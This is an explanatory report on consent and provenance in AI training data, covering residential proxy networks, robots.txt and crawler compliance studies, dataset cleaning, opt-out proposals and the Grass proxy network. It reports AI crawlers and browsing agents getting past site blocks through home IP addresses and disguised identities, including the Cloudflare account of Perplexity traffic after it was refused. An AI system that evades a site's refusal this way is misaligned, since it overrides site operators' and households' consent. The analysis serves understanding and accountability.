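# Consent and Provenance of AI Training Data Gathered Through Distributed Scraping Networks

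## How web pages become training data, and whose permission is involved

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text, most of it from the web. Companies, universities and non-profit groups gather this text with automated programs called crawlers, which fetch pages across many sites, and scrapers, which extract particular content. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many websites have asked AI crawlers not to collect their pages, and some block them. Part of the material they withhold ends up in datasets anyway. One way to collect it is through residential proxy networks, which relay a customer's requests through phones, computers and televisions in people's homes, so that each request seems to come from an ordinary home user.

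At least three parties might expect a say in whether a web page becomes training data: the operator of the website, the person who wrote the page or appears in it, and the household whose internet connection carried the request. A year later, when the page is one document among billions, anyone checking whether each party agreed will depend on the records people kept while collecting and processing it.

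### What a site's operator can see

When someone opens a web page, the browser sends a short message to the server, the computer that hosts the site, and the server sends one back. *RFC 9110*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's definition of this exchange, contains an example. The request names the file, the host, the reader's preferred languages and the software making the request, in this case a download tool named curl. The reply opens with the status code 200, meaning success, and includes the date, the length of the text and the text itself. A server that refuses a request typically sends the code 403 instead.

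The user agent and the IP address help a server identify a visitor. The user agent is the name that the software gives for itself. The standard discourages programs from using each other's names, but nothing in the protocol stops them. The IP address is the number to which the server sends its reply, so a visitor that simply invented one would not receive the page.

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, analysed 40 days of logs from 36 websites at Duke University. The logs recorded each visitor's user agent, the time, the IP address (scrambled for privacy), the network it belongs to, the page requested, the status code, the number of bytes sent and the page the visitor came from. These fields are fairly typical of what a site retains, and none of them records why the visitor wanted the page. Of the 19,250 different user agents in the logs,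 405 matched a known bot, and these accounted for about 42% of visits.

### Why a home address is worth paying for

Hosting companies and internet providers hold their IP addresses in blocks, so a site can usually look up whether a visitor comes from a data centre or a household. Data-centre ranges are public, easy to classify and routinely blocked (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining residential proxy*). Few people read the web from a data centre, so blocking these ranges turns away few readers.

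*The Light Is Blinking Red* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, gives several reasons why home IP addresses are hard to judge. Providers reassign them regularly, so a bad reputation soon passes to someone else. Browsing habits vary a great deal between households. A device that relays a stranger's traffic may carry its owner's browsing minutes later, so a site that blocks the address also turns away a real reader.

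Whether a website blocks a bot can depend on the network address it connects from. In an experiment reported in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues built test sites with different defences and sent bots to them. One defence was the free bot blocking from Cloudflare, whose services more than a fifth of websites use. Simple download tools got through it even though they identified themselves by name. From the logs, the team concluded that the blocking was working but stopped only traffic from known data centres, and these requests came from a university.

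A proxy is a computer that passes one party's request to another and returns the answer. Offices have long used proxies for security and for sharing stored copies of pages. In a residential proxy network, the customer sends a request to the seller's gateway, which picks a home device (the exit node) to contact the website. The site's log shows that household's IP address. According to Rijo, customers can request a country or city by writing it into the login name. Some customers use a new address for every request, while others keep one for up to about two hours, which suits tasks that need a login.

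Sending traffic through these services is cheap. Rijo cites an August 2026 survey of ten sellers that found advertised prices between $0.49 and $4.90 per gigabyte. The average visit in the Duke logs moved about 82 kilobytes, so a gigabyte covers about 12,000 visits of that size, and each costs a small fraction of a cent. The services also have large pools of addresses. For *Shining Light into the Tunnel* (2024), researchers sent 58.5 million test requests through two of them to their own web servers, and the requests arrived from 2,122,255 different addresses.

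AI products use residential proxies too. Fayolle and colleagues tested several tools, including BrowserUse and Skyvern, which run AI agents in the cloud that browse on a user's behalf. BrowserUse's visits came from 35 different networks and Skyvern's from 34, and almost none of the addresses were flagged as data centres. The team traced this to residential proxies.

A proxy changes the visitor's IP address but leaves most of the other clues to a scraper's identity unchanged. Most sites encrypt their connections, and an encrypted connection begins with a handshake in which the visiting software lists the encryption methods it supports. *When Handshakes Tell the Truth* (2026) explains that scraping tools often use different encryption libraries from browsers, so the list and its order can identify them. If the proxy acts as a "tunnel", as the HTTP standard calls it, it relays the data unchanged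 and the site receives the scraper's own handshake. A visitor that claims to be Chrome but has a scripting library's handshake is suspicious, even on a home connection. Sites can also check the order of the request's header fields, the timing of requests and, if the visitor runs the page's scripts, its fonts, plugins and screen size.

*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) reports that no single signal of these was enough to identify an AI agent, but that all of them together separated agents, crawlers and people without error on a test site. Fayolle and colleagues found that "stealth" settings often made a bot easier to spot, though two agents, OpenClaw and one configuration of Claude for Chrome, got past every defence they tried. Lab results like these probably overstate how well detection would work on a real site, where each false alarm turns away a reader.

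### Training, retrieval and search

A site operator who could identify every visitor would still want to know what the copy is for. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text across billions of documents. A page collected for pre-training may stay in a dataset for years, and what the model learned from it remains until the developer trains a new model. In retrieval, a chatbot fetches a page when a user asks a question and uses it to answer, often with a link. A search crawler indexes pages so they can appear in search results. Many sites that object to pre-training want to appear in search.

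The larger AI companies run separate crawlers for separate purposes. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses GPTBot to collect training data, OAI-SearchBot for search, and ChatGPT-User to fetch pages in response to users' questions. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, uses ClaudeBot, Claude-SearchBot, and Claude-User for the same purposes. A site can allow some of these crawlers and refuse others in its robots.txt, a file that lists which pages each named crawler may fetch, but the file works only if the crawler's operator chooses to obey it.

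The separation of crawlers by purpose is incomplete. If a site admits both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may use one crawl for both purposes. OpenAI also warns that robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a person started the visit, whereas Anthropic lets sites block Claude-User. Publishers object most to Google. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear complain in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a mid-2026 Cloudflare post, that Google uses one crawler for both search and AI, so publishers cannot tell which purpose a visit served. Cloudflare sells crawler controls, so it has an interest in the complaint.

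Weiss and colleagues put training at 52% of crawler requests in June 2026. SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026), using Cloudflare's public data, puts it at 41.5% in November and shows search rising from 2.6% in January to 11.6%. These percentages cover only requests from verified AI crawlers, as TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) notes of the same data. This is a large gap, because they exclude scrapers that use home internet connections and identify themselves as Chrome.

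### Three consents

Site consent is permission from the website's operator. Author consent is permission from the person who wrote the content or the person it describes. Device consent is permission from the owner of the exit node. Any one of these can be present without the others.

A forum's owner can license the whole archive to an AI company without asking its members. A robots.txt file likewise records the choice of whoever runs the site, who may not have written its content. OpenAI acknowledged in a 2024 position paper that the file is an incomplete solution because many creators do not control the sites where their work appears. A writer may also permit reuse that the site blocks, for example by putting a free licence on essays hosted on a platform closed to all crawlers. Fayolle and colleagues add that some hosting providers do not let their customers edit robots.txt, so a small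 site may appear open to crawlers only because of its host's default settings.

Device consent is independent of both. Proxyrack, a network that pays participants, recruits people who opt in. *Pathfinder* (2024), a study of internet censorship that used Proxyrack, reports that these people know about the kind of traffic involved, based on information from Proxyrack. The Pathfinder team sent requests only to its own servers, so it had the sites' permission. Another customer could use the same households to copy a newspaper that has refused. Google (2026) describes households that have not consented, because their devices arrived with proxy malware already installed or because they downloaded an app with the code hidden inside. A shop might be happy for a price-comparison firm to read its pages, and the firm could still be reading them through a television whose owner has no idea.

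Most people in this chain never say yes or no, so a developer has to decide how to treat their silence. According to *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025), the developers of Lucie, an open language model, filtered two large web collections by dropping pages from sites that refused Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web, or had no robots.txt. The more common practice is to exclude only those who object, and there is a decent case for it. The open web, including search engines, grew up on the assumption that software may read a public page unless told otherwise, and a small developer cannot write to millions of site owners. But someone who posted in 2012 had no chance to refuse a use that did not yet exist.

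### Provenance, and one forum post

*PROV-Overview* (Groth and Moreau, 2013), written for the World Wide Web Consortium, defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a piece of data, which others can use to judge its quality, reliability or trustworthiness. For training data, provenance is the record of where a text came from, when, by what means and on what terms. Consent or refusal is hard to check afterwards if nobody recorded it.

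The Data & Trust Alliance's *Data Provenance Standards* (2023) propose fields for recording a dataset's source, legal rights, privacy, generation date, data type, generation method, intended use and lineage. In April 2026, a committee member at the standards body OASIS moved to approve a draft metadata format for public review (OASIS, 2026). A careful collector could write "residential proxy" under generation method, but there is no field for whose internet connection was used to collect the data.

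An invented example shows what happens without such a record. On 4 March 2025 Ines posts on a forum for carers about her father's dementia, naming his village and medication and leaving her email address. The forum allows all crawlers at the time. On 1 May its operator changes robots.txt to refuse AI crawlers and starts blocking data-centre addresses. On 10 June a dataset vendor's scraper fetches the page anyway by routing its request through a television in somebody else's house. Ines deletes the post in September. In November the vendor sells its collection to an AI developer, which cleans it and trains a model on it in January.

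| Fact | Forum | Proxy company | Vendor's dataset | Developer's cleaned text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page address (URL) | In its log | Site name only, if the connection is encrypted | Yes | Possibly that of a copy |
| Date of the fetch | In its log | Yes | Usually | Possibly that of a copy |
| robots.txt in force | Current version, unless it saves old ones | No | Only if the scraper saved it | No |
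| Licence or terms | On a separate page | No | Rarely | No |
| Exit node | An unexplained home address | Yes | No | No |
| Deletion by Ines | Yes | No | No | No |

The father appears in none of these columns. He never had an account, and nobody at any step has a reason to ask him.

No single party has a complete record of the fetch. The forum has the television's address and a false user agent, while the proxy company has the customer's account and the exit node. Someone would have to compare the two logs to connect the vendor with the page. The vendor probably has no record of the 1 May refusal, because a scraper that ignores robots.txt has no need to download the file. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, curl and a similar tool never requested it.

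How much of a page's context survives in a dataset depends largely on the storage format. According to *LLM360 K2* (2025), Common Crawl offers one format with the full server response and the request's metadata, and another with plain text only. A vendor that keeps only the text and a URL loses most of the context. The licence is even harder to establish. To collect openly licensed web pages, *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) searched for Creative Commons notices and then checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand. Only 537 passed, because it could not confirm that the licence covered all the text on the others. Ines's page has no notice, and the forum's terms are on another page, which the scraper had no reason to fetch.

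**Cleaning.** Developers remove the web's many duplicate documents. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports that deleting exact duplicates alone cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a common kind of rule, which groups near-identical documents and keeps the one with the latest crawl date. Suppose an ad-funded site has copied the carers' forum, and the vendor's scraper reached that copy in July. Under this rule, Ines's words stay in the dataset under the address of the copying site, which does not refuse any scrapers.

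*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) filters old archive data by each site's current robots.txt, because an archive may hold pages from sites that have since closed themselves to crawlers. The filter works on the URL, so for a copied post it would check the copying site's robots.txt, find no restriction and keep the post without checking the original site's file.

Privacy cleaning has a similar side effect. Lucie's developers replaced email addresses in part of their data with random ones, which protects Ines but also removes the string she could most easily use to find her own post. The post still mentions her village and medication, because the filter only replaces email addresses.

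When Ines deletes the post, the forum's server stops serving it, but nobody tells the vendor. Deletion would be a little more likely to keep a photograph out of training data. According to *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), image collections usually circulate as lists of image addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures afresh, so later users can't download a picture that has been deleted. These lists also omit the address of the page where the picture appeared, so users can't follow it to that page's terms. Text collections contain the text itself, so deleting the post doesn't remove it from copies already collected.

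During training, the developer's software splits the documents into short units and adjusts the model to predict them, normally without including the URL. If Ines then writes to the developer and quotes the address of her old post, it will match nothing in the cleaned text. The developer might check the original files, if it still has them. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on another open model, states, "The original raw data was not kept."

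## robots.txt: from a courtesy between engineers to an AI opt-out

When the forum that Ines posted on decided to refuse AI crawlers, its operator edited robots.txt, a file that dates from the web's first years. In February 1994 Martijn Koster, then at the British company Nexor, wrote to the mailing list of the people building the web. His message, *Important* (Koster, 1994), asked them not to argue about whether "robots" (crawlers) were good or bad, since they were useful and would never go away. It proposed a standard that would let operators tell robots which parts of a server to leave alone.

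The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994), which most robot authors had agreed on by 30 June, describes practical complaints about robots that swamped servers with rapid requests, downloaded the same files repeatedly, or set off scripts such as voting forms. The remedy was a plain text file at a fixed address, which a robot could read with a single request. Three days later, Koster (1994) reported in *ANNOUNCE* that, for most robots in operation, support was already in place or promised.

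According to the 1994 text, nobody enforced the standard. The text also lists as a drawback that only the server's administrator can maintain the file. This matters more now than it did then, since authors cannot use the file to give or refuse consent.

The arrangement worked for a long time anyway. Ted Hardie, who led a NASA group of webmasters in the 1990s, gives two reasons in *Crawlers, adversaries, and exclusions* (2024), a paper for a workshop on AI and crawling. A site could punish a rude crawler by blocking its IP addresses or sending it garbage. Sites and search engines also wanted each other to succeed, because the search engine needed pages and the site wanted the readers that the search engine sent. A model trained on those pages writes its own answers and sends nobody to the source, and some of its answers replace work that the page's author might have sold. Residential proxies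 also weaken the threat of blocking, because a scraper can always rent another household's address.

### How a crawler reads the file

Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019) set out the case for an official standard: after 25 years, developers still interpreted the protocol in somewhat different ways. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published one in 2022, written by Koster and three Google employees. Under its rules, the carers' forum could have closed itself to AI crawlers with a file like this:

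```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /members/

User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /guides/
```

The file has three groups, each with one or more crawler names followed by rules. A crawler follows the group that names it, or the group marked with an asterisk if none does. The rule for GPTBot and CCBot (Common Crawl's crawler) covers every address on the site, so they crawl nothing. Googlebot isn't named, so it follows the asterisk group and may read everything outside the members' area. An address such as /guides/dementia matches both of ExampleBot's rules, and the longer match takes precedence, so ExampleBot may read the guides and nothing else.

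Operators can easily make mistakes in robots.txt. A crawler with its own group of rules ignores the asterisk group, so if the asterisk group closes /members/ and the operator later adds a Googlebot group that closes only /drafts/, Googlebot may enter /members/. Blocking crawlers by name also misses any the operator doesn't know about. A server can also send different files to different visitors, as Reddit does by showing Google a different robots.txt from the one it shows other crawlers.

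*RFC 9309* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues) states that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". It recommends a real security measure, such as a login, for anything that needs protection, and warns that listing a path in robots.txt makes that path public. A June 2022 draft (IETF, 2022) described crawlers as "expected to obey" the rules, but the final text says they are "requested to honor" them. The lawsuits against SerpApi, covered in a later section, raise the question of whether a court might still treat the file as an access control.

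The standard allows a crawler to fetch everything on a site if it finds no robots.txt file, or no group in the file that applies to it. The same is true if the server answers the request for robots.txt with any status code in the 400s, including 403. So if a site answers a bot's requests with a 403, even for robots.txt, the standard allows that bot to fetch every page. If the server answers the robots.txt request with an error in the 500s, the crawler must treat the whole site as closed.

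### The blocks after 2023

In August 2023 OpenAI published the name of its crawler, GPTBot, and explained how sites could refuse it. Google followed with Google-Extended, a name that a site can refuse to keep its pages out of Google's AI training while staying in search. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024), a study by the volunteer research group the Data Provenance Initiative, audited 14,000 web domains behind three open training datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. To track how sites' restrictions changed, the researchers gathered monthly copies of each site's robots.txt and terms of service from 2016 to 2024 from the Wayback Machine, a web archive. They counted a domain's text as restricted if the domain completely blocked at least one crawler from a group of AI companies and web archives.

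The share of restricted text in the three datasets rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to 5–7% by April 2024. Among the largest domains, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. The increase was largest for news sites, from 3% to nearly 45%.

The measure treats a site that blocks only OpenAI the same as one that blocks every crawler. Among C4's largest domains, sites that blocked OpenAI held 25.9% of the text, compared with 13.3% for Anthropic, 4.1% for Meta, and 1.0% for Google's search crawler. Lesser-known developers had an advantage because a site operator has to know a crawler's name to block it specifically. Longpre and colleagues also found that 45% of C4's text came from sites whose terms of service restricted crawling, and that a site's terms and its robots.txt frequently disagreed. Crawlers can read robots.txt automatically, but they usually ignore terms of service.

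Later counts vary widely depending on which sites are sampled. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, cites one study in which 10.6% of the million most popular sites blocked GPTBot, and another in which 60% of reputable news sites refused at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. In Lawenda's own count of 3.4 million mostly ordinary sites in five European countries, between 0.7% and 3.8% had opted out. Some operators use the file to explicitly allow AI crawlers. According to Cloudflare data cited in *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a new protocol, GPTBot is both the AI crawler that sites most often refuse by name and the one they most often allow by name.

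### Which crawlers comply

In addition to analyzing the Duke University logs, Kim and colleagues tested four versions of robots.txt on one busy site for two weeks each. The baseline disallowed three minor addresses. The second version asked bots to wait 30 seconds between requests, through an instruction that is common but not part of the standard. The third allowed most bots into only one folder, and the fourth disallowed the whole site for them. The two strictest versions exempted eight bots, mostly from search engines.

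The team measured each bot's compliance by the share of its pauses that lasted at least 30 seconds, the share of requests that stayed within the folder, and, under the full ban, the share of requests that were for robots.txt itself.

| Bot | 30-second pause | One folder only | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 48% | 100% | 100% |
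| Amazonbot (Amazon) | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Applebot (Apple) | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | 40% | 0% | 3% |
| Headless Chrome | 4% | 28% | 1% |

Averaged over all categories of bot, compliance was 62% for the 30-second pause between requests, 31% for the folder rule and 26% for the ban, and the team concludes that bots comply less as the rules get stricter. Some of that decline probably comes from how the team measured compliance. A bot that visits once an hour meets the 30-second rule without reading robots.txt, and many bots already left that much time between requests under the baseline version. Comparing each bot's behavior with the baseline is more informative. PerplexityBot and Applebot showed no statistically significant change under the ban, while GPTBot and ClaudeBot changed a great deal.

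These results come from one university site. Impostors may also have lowered some scores, because a small part of the traffic for 18 well-known bots came from networks that the real operators seldom or never use. In the full-ban test, 15 of the 47 bots never checked robots.txt.

*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) reports a similar pattern from a smaller test. Seven crawlers obeyed robots.txt, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot, while Bytespider downloaded the file but ignored it. Of 23 crawlers that third parties run for AI assistants, 20 never requested it. Hardie had cited reports from 2024 that ClaudeBot ignored robots.txt, but neither study found this. On this evidence, the crawlers that most large American AI companies use for training mostly obey robots.txt, but it is weak evidence of how visitors behave when they give no name or a false one.

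### Cloudflare and Perplexity

Perplexity runs a chatbot that answers questions by searching the web. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025), a law paper, accused the company of repeatedly ignoring robots.txt, and in August 2025 Cloudflare published the results of its own test. Cloudflare registered new domains that no search engine had indexed and disallowed all bots in their robots.txt files. When it asked Perplexity's chatbot about the domains, the chatbot described their content in detail.

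Cloudflare also reported that when sites blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, requests arrived that were identified as coming from Chrome on a Mac and used IP addresses outside Perplexity's published ranges. It estimated this traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day. When Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT, OpenAI's crawler read robots.txt and stopped. Cloudflare then removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

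A Perplexity spokesperson dismissed the post as a sales pitch and denied that the bot was Perplexity's. In a longer reply, the company said Cloudflare had wrongly attributed traffic from BrowserBase, a cloud browser service, to Perplexity, which sent BrowserBase fewer than 45,000 requests a day. The company also argued that an assistant that fetches a page because a user asked about it is acting for that user, much as a browser does, and said it doesn't store such pages or train on them.

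Perplexity may well be right about the volume, because Cloudflare had to infer who was behind millions of anonymous requests. Cloudflare also stood to gain from its findings. The test domains are harder for Perplexity to explain. No search engine had listed them, yet their content appeared in Perplexity's answers, so Perplexity must have reached them somehow, perhaps through BrowserBase. Perplexity's argument that it was acting for users is more serious, and OpenAI makes a similar one when it warns that robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User. But an assistant can identify itself when it fetches a page for a user, which lets the site decide whether to serve it.

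### Links that outlast an opt-out

Robots.txt misses some AI traffic even when nobody disguises it. CommonPool, for example, is an image collection distributed as a list of addresses. Its makers extracted 12.8 billion image addresses, with captions, from Common Crawl's archive. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* examines 2.1 million English-captioned samples from the 50 largest hosts in part of the dataset, along with those hosts' robots.txt files.

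Among samples from hosts whose robots.txt named GPTBot, 93% came from hosts that barred it from the whole site. Among samples from hosts whose file had an asterisk group, which covers crawlers the file doesn't name, only 3.9% came from hosts that barred those crawlers from the whole site. A person downloading the dataset does not, by default, use the name of any AI crawler, so only the asterisk group applies. That person can therefore collect training images from a host that has refused every AI crawler it could name.

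The list also still points users to hosts that have since opted out. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, yet the researchers found 313,920 samples on hosts whose robots.txt files bar its crawler entirely. They suspect that these hosts added the refusal after Common Crawl had archived the pages. The addresses remain in the dataset, and each new user requests the images again under a different name. Many of these robots.txt files belong to the company that stores the image, which may not be the site that published it, so they are an imperfect record of the publisher's wishes.

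### Whose choice the file records

In October 2026, Lawenda investigated who had written the opt-outs by crawling the domains that Common Crawl had recorded for Poland, Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany, and comparing each site's robots.txt with the templates that web platforms supply to customers. Of 3,445,751 reachable sites, 45,837 opted out of AI training. Platform and hosting defaults accounted for 78% of the Czech opt-outs, 71% of the Slovak ones and 15–20% in the other three countries.

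Most of the Czech and Slovak opt-outs come from a default set by Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops. In August or September 2026, it began adding a line to its customers' robots.txt files that allows search but not AI training. Owners can change the line, but about 60% of Shoptet's Czech shops have it. Without this default, the Czech opt-out rate would be 0.84% instead of 3.82%. When owners have to switch on an opt-out themselves, as with the ready-made file that Cloudflare offers its customers, at most 2.1% do.

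An AI developer who discounts opt-outs set by a platform's default, on the grounds that they express nobody's wishes, would have to apply the same reasoning to sites that are open by default. A shop whose platform adds no opt-out line to robots.txt is open to crawlers, and its owner may never have heard of the file. It is unsettled whether a platform's default counts as the rights holder's own reservation under EU law, and the section on the European opt-out returns to this question.

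Lawenda also found that researchers who start from Common Crawl's records underestimate how many sites opt out, because sites that block CCBot rarely appear in those records. In a random sample from the Slovak registry, 4.78% of the sites missing from Common Crawl's list opted out, compared with 2.94% of those on it.

### Proposals for a better signal

A site operator who wants to refuse AI training through robots.txt has to keep track of the name of every crawler that gathers training data. The IETF's AI Preferences working group, formed in early 2025, wants to replace these lists of names with a shared vocabulary for uses such as training and search, so that one line could cover every developer. A site could attach its preferences to its pages through robots.txt or in the server's response. The group originally aimed to finish in August 2025. In June 2026 it was still working on proposals,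 according to an essay by Tori Noble of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, republished on the technology blog Techdirt.

In 2025 Cloudflare introduced Content Signals, a line in robots.txt that lets a site allow or refuse search, AI answers and AI training separately. Lawenda found that this format accounted for 81% of Czech opt-outs because Shoptet uses it. An older format, the TDM Reservation Protocol, accounted for less than 2% of opt-outs in each of the five countries. Google's *Robots Refresher* (2025) predicted slow progress for new formats, since they take years to finalise and useful tools take even longer.

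Other proposals add a price. Really Simple Licensing lets a site put a line in robots.txt that points to a machine-readable licence. The licence terms can include attribution, a subscription, a fee for each crawl, or a fee each time a model uses the content in an answer. Reddit, Yahoo and Medium were among the publishers and platforms that backed the scheme at its launch in September 2025, and version 1.0 followed in December. No large AI developer had committed to pay at launch, and the licence does not stop a crawler that ignores it.

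Cloudflare's pay-per-crawl, which opened as a private test in July 2025, does stop it. The server answers an AI crawler with status code 402, "payment required", and a price. If the crawler's operator agrees to pay, Cloudflare delivers the page, collects the money and passes it to the site. Neither approach has settled the matter. *terms.txt* (September 2026) proposes another protocol for consent and payment, on the grounds that sites are using a preference signal as a licensing system.

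All of these schemes depend on crawlers identifying themselves honestly. A second IETF group, Web Bot Auth, is working on a way for bots to sign their requests cryptographically, so that other crawlers could not impersonate GPTBot. Signatures would help sites recognise honest crawlers, but a site that wants ordinary readers would still have to serve unsigned requests. A crawler that signs may therefore be charged, while a scraper that rents a residential IP address and convincingly imitates Chrome gets the page free. Higher charges increase the incentive to use such a disguise.

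### The case for an open web

Noble instead objects that these standards would be too effective at blocking legitimate users. Journalists, security researchers, price-comparison services and the Internet Archive use automated tools to read public pages, and some accessibility tools for disabled people also read pages automatically. If sites admit only bots that have signed their requests and appear on an approved list, operators could exclude competitors and critics or demand a licence fee that a university or start-up cannot pay. Noble accepts that AI bots overload some sites and that publishers have reason to worry about lost income, but argues that these problems do not justify giving every site operator a veto over lawful uses of public information.

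Voluntary signals already cause some of this exclusion. The 2024 audit by Longpre and colleagues found that, among C4's largest domains, sites blocking Common Crawl held as much of the text as sites blocking Anthropic. The blocks are understandable because AI companies train on Common Crawl's archive, but academic researchers also depend on it.

Publishers reply that the exchange that justified open access has ended. Tony Stubblebine, chief executive of the blogging platform Medium, told The Verge that "we're getting nothing in return" from AI companies, according to Slashdot's *Can Robots.txt Files Really Stop AI Crawlers?* *terms.txt* cites a Pew Research Center study of 900 American adults' browsing in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was none, and they clicked a source inside the summary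 in only 1%. Pew does not claim that the summaries caused the difference, and the figures cover search, so they are not direct evidence about training. Still, fewer clicks from search could lead a publisher to stop welcoming every crawler.

Reliable identification could also help the archivists. A site cannot easily tell whether a visitor calling itself the Internet Archive's crawler is genuine, and an operator under heavy load may block all crawlers. With signed requests, the operator could admit the archive and charge the chatbot company. But operators would have to write these exceptions, and Lawenda's figures suggest that very few would change the setting. For a small shop, the company that hosts its site would probably decide whether to admit the Internet Archive.

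## Grass: paying people in tokens to relay scraping traffic

Grass pays people in a cryptocurrency token called GRASS to relay web requests through their home internet connections, using software installed on their computers or phones. Scrapers need such connections to pass for ordinary readers. Wynd Labs, a Toronto company, developed the network, which has run since 2023 according to *GETGRASS*, a profile by Synthient, a firm that tracks residential proxies.

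Outsiders can check little of how Grass works. Own Your Mind's *Grass*, an April 2026 review by a site that holds the token, found no public code for the software on users' devices or for the servers behind it, so the best account of the mechanism is the company's own.

### From installation to payment

A new user downloads a browser extension, a desktop app or an Android app, creates an account and stays connected. Grass (2025) says it knows each user's email address, username, wallet address and IP address. Grass' *FAQ* requires users to be at least 18 and bars VPNs, which would hide the home IP address that customers are paying for.

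When a customer wants pages from an online shop, the request starts at a server that Grass calls the validator. According to *Validator*, a page of Grass's technical documentation, this server sets up the encrypted connection to the website and keeps the keys. A second server, the router, passes the encrypted packets to a user's device, called the exit node. The device forwards them to the shop and sends the shop's encrypted reply back to the router. Grass tells users that their device can see only a packet's destination. The shop logs the household's IP address, although nobody in the household can read the page.

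The validator checks the data that devices return. Grass gives each device a reputation score based on whether its data is complete, consistent and on time, and how often the device is available. Devices get more traffic if they have better scores and are in places that customers want. Grass turns the pages into structured datasets and sells them to AI labs. It also sells Live Context Retrieval, which fetches current web pages for a model that is answering a prompt, so not all of its AI traffic is for training.

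Users earn points, which later become tokens at a time and rate that Grass decides. Grass awards Uptime Points for staying connected, whether or not any traffic passes through the device. It also divides 1,000,000 Network Points a day among devices in proportion to the traffic each carries. In Grass's example, a device that carries 10 GB of the network's 100,000 GB in a day, or 0.01%, earns 100 Network Points. Users also indefinitely earn 20% of the Uptime Points of anyone they recruit, 10% from those people's recruits and 5% from the level after that.

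### What runs today

The network relays traffic and has paid out tokens, but the cryptographic record meant to trace each dataset to its source may not exist yet. Grass says in its documentation that it is "building" a rollup, a secondary blockchain that processes records in batches and posts proofs of them to a main one, in this case Solana. Own Your Mind noted that Grass had said throughout 2024 and 2025 that the rollup would launch soon, and could not confirm that it was live. Noda writes in *Grass Protocol*, a May 2026 post on a blockchain vendor's blog, that every dataset already has an on-chain record of its origin, but does not point to one.

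| Part | State | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Users' devices | Running | Users, with Grass' closed software |
| Routers | Running | Providers that Grass approves |
| Validator | Running as a single central entity, according to the documentation; a committee is promised | Grass |
| Customers, storage and sales | Running | Grass |
| GRASS token | Trading since October 2024 | Anyone can trade it; Grass sets the rewards |
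| Proof of each fetch, and a ledger of datasets | Promised; no outside confirmation | Grass |

Grass, which calls itself decentralized, uses devices spread over 190 countries, but the company handles almost everything else, including deciding what to fetch and for whom.

### Four-tenths of a gigabyte a day

ASXN's *Grass Protocol*, written by analysts who held the token, reported in January 2025 that the network had over 2.5 million nodes and scraped more than 100 terabytes a day. A month later Grass claimed over 3 million nodes and more than a petabyte (1,000 terabytes) a day. By April 2026 the claims had reached 8.5 million nodes and 3 petabytes a day.

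Sources differ on what the 8.5 million figure counts. Own Your Mind repeats it as monthly active nodes, while MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, calls them registered users, which could include people who signed up once and left. Grass' listing in the Chrome Web Store mentions 8.5 million people but shows 1,000,000 users of the extension. Others may use the desktop or phone app, but Own Your Mind also reports only 1 million devices connected at any one time.

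One petabyte a day spread over 2.5 million nodes is 0.4 GB per node per day. The 2026 claims give almost the same result, 0.35 GB. A household would hardly notice 0.4 GB a day, which averages about 37 kilobits a second. DePIN Hub's *Grass 102*, a repost of a company Q&A, gives a limit of 0.3% of a household's bandwidth, and the traffic stays under that limit on any connection faster than about 12 megabits a second. The device receives each page and then sends it on, so the month's total is 12 GB in each direction.

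But 0.4 GB a day is a lot of browsing. Grass's FAQ describes a user's computer as "checking a random website every once in a while". The average visit in the Duke University logs used 82 kilobytes, so 0.4 GB would be about 4,900 visits a day, or one every 18 seconds. Grass collects a lot of video, so the real number of requests is probably much lower, but a household that read the FAQ would still not expect that many.

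When Wynd announced a $3.5 million seed round in late 2023, it said users would be able to earn up to $30 a month once the product left its test phase, according to DL News' *Company behind passive income app Grass raises $3.5m*. The first payment came on 28 October 2024, when Grass gave away 100 million tokens. Own Your Mind reports that 2.06 million wallets claimed 88% of them, an average of about 43 tokens each. That morning the price reached $1.00 on one exchange, according to Blockworks' *Solana wallets buckle as 2.8M addresses angle for Grass airdrop*. OKX, another exchange, valued the giveaway at about $200 million, or $2 a token, using the average price over the next 30 days. The average wallet therefore received roughly $43 to $86. The higher figure is just under three months of earnings at the promised maximum, though some users had been connected for a year. Heavy recruiters earned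 far more than the average, and some people probably ran several accounts.

Grass could not have paid everyone $30 a month. Paying that to the 1 million devices connected at any one time would have cost $360 million a year. Blockworks Research's *Grass sells the news* puts revenue at $17 million for all of 2025 and about the same for the first half of 2026. If Grass had split all of its 2025 revenue among the 3 million nodes it claimed in February 2025, each would have received 47 cents a month.

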